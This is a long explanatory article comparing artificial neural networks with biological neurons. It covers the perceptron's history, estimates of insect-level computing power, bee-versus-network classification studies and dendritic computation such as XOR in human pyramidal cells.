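# The gap between artificial neural networks and biological brains, and how quickly it could close

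## What do artificial neural networks take from the brain, and what do they leave out?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that consists of many copies of one small calculation. The people who devised the calculation in the 1940s and 1950s modeled it on the nerve cell, and programmers still speak of "neurons" and the "connections" between them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators and the program that beat the world's best Go players all use these networks.

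People have long disagreed about what can be concluded from the name that artificial and biological neural networks share. One side holds that artificial networks are crude simplifications of the brain, that today's machines are at about the level of an insect, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, is therefore a long way off. The other side answers that neuroscientists know too little to say which details of the brain matter, and that engineers can advance quickly without copying them. Following either argument requires knowing what the networks borrowed from biology and what their inventors left out, often deliberately.

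### The cell

A neuron is a cell that specialises in passing signals. It receives most of them on its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. Each signal crosses a synapse, a junction between two neurons. At most synapses, the sending neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter into a narrow gap, and the chemical raises the receiving neuron's voltage (excitation) or lowers it (inhibition). These small changes combine on their way to the cell body. If the voltage there passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon to synapses on other cells.

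The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. One spike looks much like the next, so a neuron can signal an amount by firing faster or slower. The magazine's example is a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, which fires more often the further the maggot's body stretches.

Connections also change with experience. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use and weaker without it. Computing researchers took from him the idea that learning consists largely of adjusting connections.

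### The formula

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, reduced the neuron to a switch. At each time step, a neuron in their model is either on or off. It fires if at least a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active together and none of its inhibitory synapses are. The wiring never changes. Networks of these switches can compute any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over recent inputs, except those that require a neuron to fire when all the inputs have been silent.

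McCulloch and Pitts drew a small net that reproduces an illusion of heat. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels briefly hot, while one that stays feels only cold. In the net, a "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. A "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps.

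McCulloch and Pitts knew that they were simplifying. Their model neuron has no working dendrites. Every synapse sits on the cell body, and its position there makes no difference. They accepted that learning is a lasting physical change in the nervous system, but showed only that a net with fixed connections could imitate the effects of learning. They wrote that neither of them "conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation."

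The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning to the model. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a hypothetical machine in which an artificial retina feeds "association" cells, which feed "response" cells. An association cell adds up its excitatory and inhibitory impulses and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Each association cell also has a "value", the strength of the impulses it sends out. Activity raises that value, so a response that once followed a stimulus becomes more likely to follow it again. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) called his neuron "a direct descendant" of the one from 1943. He also complained that people mistook the perceptron for a pattern-recognition gadget, when he meant it as a model of the brain simple enough to analyse.

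Modern networks give every connection its own adjustable number, a weight, and the artificial neuron (or unit) now looks like this:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and y is the output. The bias b replaces the old threshold, with its sign reversed. The function f is a simple curve or cut-off that turns the sum into the output. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

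For example, a unit with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of −0.3 computes the sum (0.8 × 1) + (−0.4 × 0.5) − 0.3 = 0.3. A popular choice of f, the rectified linear function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.3. An all-or-nothing switch set at zero would output 1 for the same sum. The negative weight acts like an inhibitory synapse, so raising the second input from 0.5 to 1.25 lowers the sum to zero.

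An artificial neuron's output of 0.3 has no obvious counterpart in a biological neuron, which either spikes or does not. The usual solution is to compare the output with the biological neuron's firing rate over a short period rather than with a single spike, as *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains.

### From one unit to a language model

Engineers arrange units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Layers let a network solve problems such as detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that the simplest perceptrons cannot do this. Three units in two layers are enough. Unit A adds the two inputs, unit B adds them and subtracts 1 (giving zero if the result is negative), and unit C takes A's output minus twice B's. With one input on, A gives 1, B gives 0 and C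 gives 1. With both on, A gives 2, B gives 1 and C gives 0. The cut-off at zero in B is essential, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. In networks that recognise images, early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger shapes such as ears or faces. This progression is a second borrowing from biology, since David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found a similar one in the visual cortex of cats.

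Training sets the weights of a large network, and the standard method is backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error. Suppose the unit in the worked example should have given 0.5 instead of 0.3, so its output is 0.2 too low. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by the same amount, because its input is 1, but the same increase in the second weight has half the effect, because its input is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to 0.82 and −0.39 and the bias to −0.28, and the output rises to 0.345. The calculation then works backwards to the unit's inputs. The input of 0.5 arrived through a negative weight, so a smaller value would have raised the output. If another unit produced that input, its weights are adjusted to reduce it. A computer repeats this for every parameter over an enormous number of examples. Quanta Magazine credits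 the computer scientist Paul Werbos with the method and a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues with making it influential, though Rosenblatt had already written a section headed "Back-Propagating Error Correction Procedures". The 1986 version did not come directly from neuroscience.

A modern language model uses the same ingredients on a far larger scale. The program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers, which are also parameters. The lists then pass through dozens of layers. Part of each layer consists of ordinary units like the one above. Another part, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. It multiplies the numbers for two tokens together and adds up the products to get a relevance score, then turns the scores into proportions and uses them as weights in a sum. The model computes these weights afresh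 for each text, using parameters learned in training. After the last layer, it gives every possible next token a probability. In the main phase of training, backpropagation adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. In use, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes the units in such models as only a slightly improved version of the 1943 neuron.

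### What is missing

The table lists the main features of the brain that a standard artificial network lacks or handles very differently. Nearly every row has exceptions, because researchers have tried adding several of these features to artificial networks.

| Feature | What it does in the brain | What a standard network has |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in dendrites | Branches combine and transform signals before they reach the cell body | One sum per unit; a connection has a strength but no position |
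| Spike timing | The moment and pattern of spikes can carry information | Each unit outputs a number, with no spikes to time |
| Many cell types | Different cells excite, inhibit or pace one another, with different chemicals | Large groups of units that share one formula |
| Neuromodulators | Chemicals such as dopamine change how many neurons respond and learn at once | No direct counterpart |
| Glial cells | These non-neuronal cells support neurons, and also receive and pass on signals | No counterpart |
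| Local learning rules | A synapse changes according to the activity of the cells it joins and the chemicals around it | Backpropagation, which starts from an error at the network's output |
| Dense feedback connections | Later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones | Signals that mostly run forward, from input to output |
| Innate wiring | Genes lay out circuits before experience, so a newborn animal can already act | A layout that engineers choose, with weights that usually start out random |

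Critics most often object that artificial neural networks leave out dendrites. A voltage fades as it travels along a dendrite, so a synapse's position affects what it can do, and neighbouring synapses can interact before any signal reaches the cell body. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the model's most damaging simplification is treating the whole cell as a single point. Researchers have tried to measure the loss, and Quanta Magazine puts one biological neuron at the equivalent of five to eight layers of artificial ones.

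Neuromodulators pose a different problem because they don't belong to any single connection. They spread across regions of the brain and act over seconds to minutes, but their effects can still be specific. Molecules from different branches of the same neuron can affect whether a mouse runs or stops. Mac Shine, a systems neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, told Quanta Magazine, "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network."

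The brain has a great deal of feedback, and its parts do not wait for a common clock. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, is "solely feedforward and synchronous", in the words of the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. Within a single pass, a language model has no feedback from later layers to earlier ones, but it does take each token it produces back in as input for the next one.

Backpropagation is perhaps the part of artificial neural networks that critics most often call biologically implausible. It needs error signals to travel backwards through the network, but neurons normally send spikes in only one direction. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the brain's feedback connections could carry such signals along a separate route, but notes that, as of 2019, nobody had convincingly shown the brain doing this.

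Rosenblatt based the perceptron on the assumption that the brain's most important networks are largely random at birth, with minimal genetic constraints, and that experience then shapes them. Artificial networks still commonly start with random weights, but their layout is not random. An engineer who models an image network on the visual cortex supplies some of the structure that genes supply in an animal.

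### The argument and the reply

Hardly anyone disputes that most of these features are missing. The dispute is over what follows, and the case for expecting slow progress runs as a chain:

1. Today's machines are at the level of an insect.
2. The units inside them are far simpler than biological neurons.
3. The missing detail matters, because intelligence of the human kind depends on it.
4. Nobody will be able to supply that detail soon.

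Human-level machines are therefore far off. "Insect level" can refer to computing power, network size or behaviour, and the opening claim changes depending on which is meant.

Writers tend to defend only parts of the chain. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that the units are too simple and that the simplicity matters. It attributes the industry's vast spending on data and chips directly to the failure to go back and correct the 1943 model. Srikanth Ramaswamy, head of a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a human brain does, and that he expects added biological detail to play a huge role in changing that.

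The computer scientist Peter Bentley put more weight on organisation than on the single cell. In his essay for a European Parliament collection, *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), he argued that a trillion simulated neurons will not outdo a human brain through numbers alone, because each kind of problem needs its own structure, and researchers have to discover those structures by slow trial and error. He added that not understanding how the biological brain works slows progress considerably. STOA (2017), the Parliament's technology assessment service, recorded his view at the workshop behind the collection that AI will never have the general intelligence it would need to pose a significant threat to humanity. The computational neuroscientist Vasilaki (2018) similarly wrote in *Worried about AI taking over the world?* that researchers have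 little idea how intelligence emerges in the brain and are not close to a computer model of a human brain.

The reply comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. The first is that nobody knows enough to say that the missing detail matters. A neuron is a living cell and has to do many things simply to stay alive. It tires, recycles its neurotransmitters and responds to the concentration of salt around it, and a complete description of all this would not by itself show which parts produce intelligence. Someone who makes this argument can accept that machines are at insect level and that their units are simple, and still ask what evidence shows that the difference matters. Bentley and Vasilaki cite the same lack of knowledge as a reason to expect slow progress.

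The other version is the engineering claim that machines can progress without that knowledge, whatever the brain turns out to need. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* argues on theoretical grounds that an artificial network with enough units can approximate practically any function from inputs to outputs, including the one that a biological neuron computes. On this view, a network with simpler units needs more of them, but their simplicity doesn't limit what it can do. For instance, where a biological neuron responds to a pattern of spikes over ten moments, an artificial substitute can receive the whole pattern at once from ten units. The essay leaves open whether engineers can train a network to perform the functions they want. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, described the aim to Quanta Magazine as "discovering new routes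 to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. Someone who takes this position can accept that a brain needs every feature in the table and still deny that a machine does.

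## Are today's machines at the level of an insect?

Today's AI systems are above insect level in computing power and network size, but no single rank fits their behaviour. Ordinary personal computers reached the insect range of computing power around 1999, and the machines that run today's AI are far above it. A large language model has many times more parameters than an insect has synapses. It can also write a working computer program, which no insect can do. But engineers still struggle to build machines that cope with the outdoors as well as a bee, which can fly to a distant flower, land on it and find its way home.

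### Where the rating comes from

The comparison with insects goes back to estimates of computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how fast a computer would need to be to do the brain's work. He started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its function fairly well and engineers had already written programs that did something similar.

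The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre signals whether there is an edge or some movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

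The last step is the weakest because it assumes that a cubic millimetre of tissue does about the same amount of computing everywhere in the brain. Moravec himself called it a "risky extrapolation" in a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). Scaling by the number of neurons gives a very different answer of 1 million MIPS for the brain, since by his figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000.

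Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He had no measurement of that fraction, so the agreement is only weak evidence for his estimate for the brain.

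To rate insects, Moravec divided 100 million MIPS by 100 billion neurons, which gave 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. At that rate, a housefly with 100,000 neurons is worth 100 MIPS. If he had divided the retina's 1,000 MIPS by the number of neurons in the retina, the fly would have rated 1 MIPS. His published figures for insects range from 1 to 100 MIPS. *Power and Presence*, a book chapter (Moravec, 1998), equates "insect brainpower" with 1 MIPS, and the 2000 essay assigns 10 MIPS to "middling insects". The table lists the figures from all three texts.

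| MIPS | Moravec's animal | What machines of that power did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An insect, at the low end | Followed a white line |
| 10 | A middling insect or the tiniest fish | Mapped and navigated corridors |
| 100 | A housefly | Followed roads |
| 1,000 | A guppy | Built detailed 3D maps of their surroundings |
| 50,000 | A rat | No robot at the time |
| 5 million | A monkey | No robot, though Deep Blue's chess chips came fairly close |
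| 100 million | A human | No robot at the time |

The steps are rough estimates. The same essay puts a mouse at 100,000 MIPS, twice its figure for a rat, even though a mouse has a smaller brain.

Moravec concluded in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that personal computers "matched insect nervous systems" in 1999. He meant that they were fast enough to run a very efficient program that does what an insect's nervous system does, not that anyone had written such a program or that a computer could simulate the insect's cells. A real neuron can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second, and 1,000 instructions are probably too few to reproduce that.

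Later speakers applied the comparison to behaviour. In a Big Think interview recorded on September 29, 2010, the physicist Michio Kaku said that the most advanced robots had the "collective intelligence and wisdom of a cockroach", and specified a lobotomized one. He said they took about six hours to cross a room and saw lines and circles without recognizing them as chairs and tables. This picture of robotics was already old. It resembles Moravec's account of the Stanford Cart, a robot that needed five hours to cover 30 metres in 1980 and whose performance he called "sluglike". By 2000, Moravec's own mapping program was processing more than one camera view per second.

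James Marshall, a professor of theoretical and computational biology at the University of Sheffield, rated machines even lower. In a Templeton World Charity Foundation podcast, he recalled realising that bees, with only a million neurons, were "well in advance" of artificial intelligence and robotics. According to Fortune (2022), he thinks AI would have progressed faster if researchers had paid more attention to animals with simpler brains than ours.

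### Computing power

A language model's speed gives a rough estimate of the computing power it uses. For each token, a standard model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a small model with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 billion operations. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses a median speed of 30 tokens a second for language models in benchmark tests. At that speed, the small model performs 60 billion operations a second, or 60,000 MIPS if each operation counts as one instruction. That is 600 times the top of Moravec's insect range and slightly more than his figure for a rat.

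GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At only ten tokens a second, it would perform 3.5 trillion operations a second, or 3.5 million MIPS, which is most of the way to Moravec's figure for a monkey. An arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as a computer instruction, but the difference is far too small to put either model at the level of a housefly.

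Other methods give higher estimates for insects than Moravec's. One estimate, described below, puts a honeybee's brain at about 13 billion operations a second. That is 130 times Moravec's figure for the housefly, though the bee has only ten times as many neurons. The small language model still uses more than four times the honeybee estimate.

But computing power only limits what a program could do, and a machine can have plenty of it and still behave worse than an insect. For example, according to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the smartest commercial robots of the 1990s ran at 10 MIPS, which is insect level on Moravec's scale. That was just enough to track a few landmarks that a programmer had chosen for each stretch of the route. A blocked corridor or a shifted bar code easily confused the robots. Customers wanted six months of work between mistakes and routinely sent back robots that ran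 perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs or got stuck in a corner.

### Parameters and synapses

*GPT-175bee*, a half-joking post on the forum LessWrong, measures network size in bees, with one bee equal to a billion parameters. That is roughly the number of synapses it estimates for a honeybee's mushroom bodies, a part of the insect brain involved in learning and memory. The estimate multiplies about 140,000 neurons, after correcting for overcounting, by 7,000 synapses per neuron, a figure for the human brain.

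On this scale, GPT-3 equals 175 bees, which is close to a hedgehog or a quail. PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, is close to a chinchilla. The human neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, equals 140,000 bees. Estimates for the whole human brain run from about 100 trillion synapses to the 10¹⁵ in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, so a person has about 190 to 1,900 times as many synapses as PaLM has parameters. These comparisons could easily be wrong by a factor of a few, since the post's figure for the bee is not a direct count of synapses, but no likely correction would bring PaLM down to the level of an insect.

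A more serious problem is that parameters and synapses function differently, even though they store similar amounts of information. The post treats them alike because a synapse's strength holds about five bits of recoverable information, while engineers can compress a parameter to eight bits, or even four, without losing much performance.

A single parameter often does the job of many synapses. A typical image network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so one parameter can help detect an edge in thousands of places. An eye can't share connections like this, so each patch of the image needs its own synapses. A language model likewise reuses its parameters for every token. Its attention weights act as temporary connections between tokens, but they aren't included in the parameter count.

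A synapse has a position, timing and chemistry, all of which a parameter lacks. It can also keep changing throughout an animal's life, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training.

Readers of *GPT-175bee* disagreed about whether a parameter or a synapse contributes more to ability. One thought that language models get ten or a hundred times as much ability out of each parameter as a brain gets out of each synapse, at least after very long training. Another replied that the total computation used in training matters much more than the number of parameters, because a small network with long training can match a large one with short training. Children have more synapses than adults, so ranking ability by synapse count alone would place children above adults.

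Astral Codex Ten uses a story to make a more general point, that a machine may lack something other than size. A scientist in Victorian Britain wants to predict when people will travel through space. The scientist measures the moon, which already travels through space, and predicts that ships will do the same once they are as big. Ships were getting bigger at the time, but their size wasn't what kept them from travelling through space.

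### The bee and the image classifier

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to connect computing power with behaviour in a 2020 report on when human-level AI might arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten, she noted that DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft uses about as much computing power as a honeybee and seems about equally impressive. The newsletter replied, "Impressive at what?" Playing StarCraft and gathering nectar are unrelated skills, so judging them equally impressive rests on a feeling.

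A better test would compare bees and programs on the same task. In 2021 an Open Philanthropy intern who posted on LessWrong as guicost chose few-shot image classification, in which the learner sees one or a few examples of each category and then has to sort new images. If Cotra was right that ability roughly follows computing power, programs with about as much computing power as a bee should perform about as well as a bee.

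The bees' results came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture at the entrance to the second chamber. Through a transparent wall it could then see four more pictures, each with a tube beside it. Only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water, and the first tube the bee landed on counted as its answer. During training, which took three days and about 80 rewarded visits per bee, the bees only had to find a picture identical to the sample. Then the researchers changed the task so that the right answer was a different picture from the same category as the sample. The categories were star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes.

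The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They had done no better when the pictures were identical, which suggests that eyesight limited them more than learning did. guicost estimated that a bee saw each picture at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels. The bees may have done some of their learning during the tests, because the researchers kept rewarding correct choices, although the researchers tried to limit this by breaking the tests into short sessions.

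The program in the comparison was an image network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. Given one labelled 32-by-32-pixel image from each of five categories, it classified new images with 72.8% accuracy. The bees scored 60% with four categories, and guicost estimated that this would fall to about 55% with five. The network did better even though guicost had picked it as the weakest program on the list, and so the closest to the bees. The best program reached about 90%. The bees' pictures may have been somewhat harder, since two of their four categories were similar-looking flowers.

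The next step was to compare the computing power that each used. For the network this is fairly simple. Scaling down the known cost of a similar network gives about 20 million FLOP (arithmetic operations) per image. For the bee, guicost borrowed estimates from research on human neurons:

- A billion synapses, each active about 0.3 times a second and worth 10 FLOP each time, make 3 billion FLOP per second.
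- A million neurons, each needing 10,000 FLOP per second to work out when to fire, make another 10 billion.
- About a third of the total of 13 billion belongs to the mushroom bodies, which guicost took to be the part that does this task. That leaves about 4 billion.
- A bee needs perhaps five seconds to choose, so one choice costs about 20 billion FLOP.

The bee therefore used about 1,000 times as much computation as the network. But nearly every number for the bee is a guess, and guicost in effect called the five seconds "somewhat arbitrary", since the 2004 experiment did not report the time. The estimates for human neurons also have wide ranges. The bee used about 17 times as much computation as the network if all of them take their lowest values, and up to about 90,000 times as much if they all take their highest.

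Rohin Shah, the editor of the Alignment Newsletter, replied that the comparison favours the network. Its designers optimised it for one job, while a bee uses the same brain and eyes to detect movement, judge distance and much else. The bee's skill at classification is probably also more general. In addition, the bee's landings may understate how well it recognises pictures. A bee that recognises the right picture 90% of the time might fly to the matching tube only 60% of the time, because it sometimes wants to do something else.

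Shah guessed that these problems called for a correction by a factor of about 50. He applied it to Cotra's question of how much computing power an AI would need to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Without the correction, the bee result implies that such an AI would need a thousandth of a human brain's computing power. With it, Shah's estimate was about a twentieth. He expected the AI to need broad understanding, so its advantage over the brain would be smaller than that of a program that only sorts pictures.

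guicost accepted that the comparison was "stacked against bees in various ways". The figures cover only the computation for a single choice, and another reader objected that programs do most of their computing during training. Bees also learned from far fewer examples, although evolution may have given them useful knowledge in advance. When guicost put the thousandfold ratio into Cotra's forecast, the middle date for such an AI moved from around 2050 to around 2035, but the post recommended a much smaller change, to about 2045.

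For the insect rating, the accuracy figures are more useful than the thousandfold ratio because they depend on fewer guesses. A modest program from 2019 did at least as well as bees on one of the hardest visual tasks researchers have given them. That is good evidence against the idea that machines in general are still below insect level, but the task covers only a small part of what a bee can do.

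### How few neurons a bee's task needs

Bees have learned to recognise photographs of particular human faces, and to tell paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso. A simulation suggests that part of this work needs very few neurons.

MaBouDi and colleagues built a simplified computer model of the path from a bee's eye to its mushroom bodies (*A neuromorphic model of active vision*, 2025). The simulated bee flies sideways past a picture and takes in five overlapping views. Signals pass from 5,625 light detectors to 625 neurons in the next stage, then to 250, and then to 50 in the lobula, the last stage before the mushroom bodies. Each lobula neuron combines signals from five neurons in the stage before it, with delays that make the signals from all five views arrive together. This means a lobula neuron can respond to, for example, a diagonal edge moving across the eye at a certain speed.

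The model first adjusted these connections by scanning 100 pictures of flowers and natural scenes, without any reward. It then learned to choose between pairs of patterns through simulated reward and punishment. When it scanned only the lower half of the patterns, as real bees do, it distinguished a plus sign from a multiplication sign at least 96% of the time. Its accuracy was only about 60% when it scanned the whole pattern, and no better when it stayed still. Scanning the lower half greatly simplified a task that might otherwise require a bigger brain.

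The researchers then reduced the number of lobula neurons. With 36, the model could still learn to pick out a human face. With 16, it could handle simpler patterns but not faces, and with four it responded only to vertical and horizontal edges. The figure of 36 covers only one stage of the model, which still needs the light detectors and neurons that feed the lobula and the learning circuit that comes after it.

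The model also failed a test that real bees pass, which involves recognising how differently angled lines are arranged across the four quarters of a pattern. MaBouDi and colleagues suspect that the simulated scan is too short and rigid. The model always scans in the same five steps at a constant speed, whereas a real bee adapts its flight to the pattern and probably remembers what it has already seen.

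A feat that sounds advanced, like recognising a face, may need little machinery. The bee's real achievement may be something observers barely notice, like deciding where to fly to see better. Ranking animals and machines by how impressive their feats sound will often give the wrong order.

### Is the insect's part the harder part?

Someone who thinks today's machines are at the level of an insect can accept everything so far and still argue that machines have only done the easy part. On this view, navigating a changing world is harder than writing or calculating, and a machine that can't do what a bee does lacks most of intelligence.

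Moravec gave the best-known argument for this in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years competing to find food, escape danger and protect their young. Evolution had time to make perception and movement extremely good, and people now do both without noticing the effort. Long arithmetic is a recent skill, and we're very bad at it. Tens of billions of neurons process only about one digit a second. If an engineer rewired the same brain as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would outperform the early computers by a factor of a million.

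Tasks that people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. Early AI researchers saw computers do the work of thousands of clerks and assumed that other human skills would soon follow. But when they attached cameras and arms to the computers, the machines took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks, and often failed.

A defender of the insect rating can extend the paradox to language models. Writing, mathematics and programming are also recent on an evolutionary scale, so success at them might mean as little as success at arithmetic did in the 1950s. Olin-Ammentorp supports part of this with the example of a driver who hears a strange rumble from the front right wheel after a turn. The driver picks that sound out from the traffic, the weather and the normal noise of the car, decides that it matters and puts a question into words. A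 language model can help only after that, when much of the hard work of perception is already done. In 2025, Olin-Ammentorp still counted natural environments among the places where animals thrive and AI struggles.

This is a good reason not to infer general ability from skill with text, but a much weaker reason to think human-level machines are far off. Moravec himself didn't think they were. He thought robots had failed at perception because their computers were too slow, and computers were getting faster. He expected the first generation of robots to be as capable as a lizard, and later ones to match a mouse and then a monkey. The lizard-like robots would do almost any simple chore someone programmed. Only the monkey-like ones would know the names and uses of things and take account of people's beliefs and goals.

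Language models didn't follow that order. They could discuss what a candle is for, or what a dinner guest might be thinking, before they could clear the table. If machines can acquire the skills of higher rungs before those of lower ones, failure on a low rung doesn't show how far they are from the top. The paradox also supports this conclusion, because if a bee's skills really are harder to build than a mathematician's, machines may match the mathematician first. A machine could then be very advanced and still not be as good as a bee.

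How much the missing skills matter depends on the definition of human-level AI. A definition that covers only mental work, such as research or programming, doesn't require a machine to fly, land or find its way home. If the definition includes repairing roofs and looking after children, physical skills could take machines longest to acquire, and progress with text would be a poor guide to how long that takes.

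## How much can a single biological neuron compute?

A single biological neuron can do work that takes several artificial units, and researchers have needed hundreds of units to imitate one cell closely. Critics are right that the artificial neuron is much simpler, but the size of the difference is far less certain. One kind of network needed about 10 million parameters to imitate a simulated brain cell, and another kind later did it with about 8,000.

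### The exclusive-or problem

The classic test is exclusive or, or XOR, the two-input task that defeated the simplest perceptrons. No choice of weights lets a single unit solve it. Suppose that each input is 0 or 1 and that the unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. The task sets four conditions:

- With neither input on, the unit stays silent, so b ≤ 0.
- With only the first input on, it fires, so w₁ + b > 0.
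- With only the second input on, it fires, so w₂ + b > 0.
- With both on, it stays silent, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is zero or negative, −b is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be above zero, which contradicts the last condition. An input that can make the unit fire by itself must increase the sum, so two such inputs together must also make it fire.

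The same is true of any unit whose output never falls as its sum rises, including the rectified linear units in many modern networks. The obstacle is the shape of the curve f, and one unit with a hump-shaped curve could solve the problem. If both weights are 1 and the bias is 0, the sum is the number of inputs that are on, so a curve that is high at 1 and zero at 0 and 2 gives the right output.

### A dendrite that responds most to moderate input

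In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues reported in *Science* that some human dendrites have a response of roughly this shape. They studied pyramidal neurons, the most common excitatory cells in the cortex, from its second and third layers. Such research depends on tissue that surgeons remove when treating epilepsy or tumours. The researchers recorded simultaneously from the cell body and the apical dendrite, the long trunk that rises from the top of the cell.

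The dendrite produced a previously unknown kind of electrical pulse, carried by calcium. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) explains that these pulses are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and shrink as the input gets stronger, so they are not all-or-nothing.

Gidon and colleagues then built the effect into a computer model of the cell. In the model, the apical dendrite computes XOR, producing a pulse when either of two inputs arrives alone but not when both arrive together. The cell body computes OR, firing if at least one dendritic input reaches threshold, and the outermost and lower branches compute AND, responding only when inputs coincide.

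*Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) uses a later version of the model, in which the current driving each pulse depends on the dendrite's voltage when the pulse begins. With the paper's settings, the current halves for about every 8 millivolts that this voltage is above the threshold. Two inputs together hold the dendrite at a high voltage, so each new pulse is too weak to count as a spike. The high voltage also spreads to the cell body and stops it from firing.

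Li and colleagues tested whether this works when signals arrive at irregular times, as they do in a living brain. The XOR pattern appeared in at least 18 of 20 runs in every condition they repeated, and also in models of human cells with different shapes. The pattern did not appear at all when all the synapses were active at the same instant, because the voltage fell back too soon.

The recordings support the hump-shaped response, but the evidence for XOR comes from models. Li and colleagues say that only experiments on living neurons can show whether the full response occurs under natural conditions. Even if it does, three artificial units in two layers can compute XOR, so the result would show that a neuron can do more than a single artificial unit, but not that it can do more than a large network.

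### Branches as units

A neuron can compute more than a single artificial unit can, even without an unusual kind of pulse. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel modelled a pyramidal neuron as a two-layer network. In their model, each dendritic branch acts as a unit that adds up the inputs from its own synapses and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The cell body then adds up the branches' results and converts the sum into the cell's output.

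In such a cell, the location of an input matters. Suppose a branch passes on a signal only if at least three of its synapses are active, and the cell fires if any branch passes one on. Three active synapses on one branch make the cell fire, but three on separate branches do not. An artificial unit with equal weights would get the same sum in both cases.

If every synapse is excitatory and every curve rises, more input can never reduce the output, so this cell still can't solve XOR. But it can tell apart many combinations of inputs that would give the same result in a single sum.

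The number of branches that can act independently therefore affects how much a cell can do. In simulations that Shapira and colleagues describe, human pyramidal neurons from layers 2 and 3 could produce about 25 separate dendritic spikes at once, compared with 14 in the equivalent rat cells. The human cells also have about ten times the memory capacity of the rat cells, according to a formula based on the numbers of branches and synapses.

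### Imitating a cell millisecond by millisecond

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem made the best-known measurement of a neuron's complexity. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), they asked how large an artificial network must be to reproduce everything a neuron does with its inputs.

The first trial used the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a very simple neuron that adds up its inputs, whose effect fades over time, and spikes when the total reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) imitated it almost perfectly. This was a useful check on the method, since this neuron does little more than an artificial unit with a memory.

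The main target was a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. It included the cell's three-dimensional shape and 12 kinds of ion channel (the pores that let electrical charge in and out) in each piece of dendrite. The researchers spread excitatory and inhibitory synapses over the whole dendritic tree and sent them random spike trains whose rates kept changing. At its busiest, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses active once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones active four times a second. The simulated cell fired about once a second.

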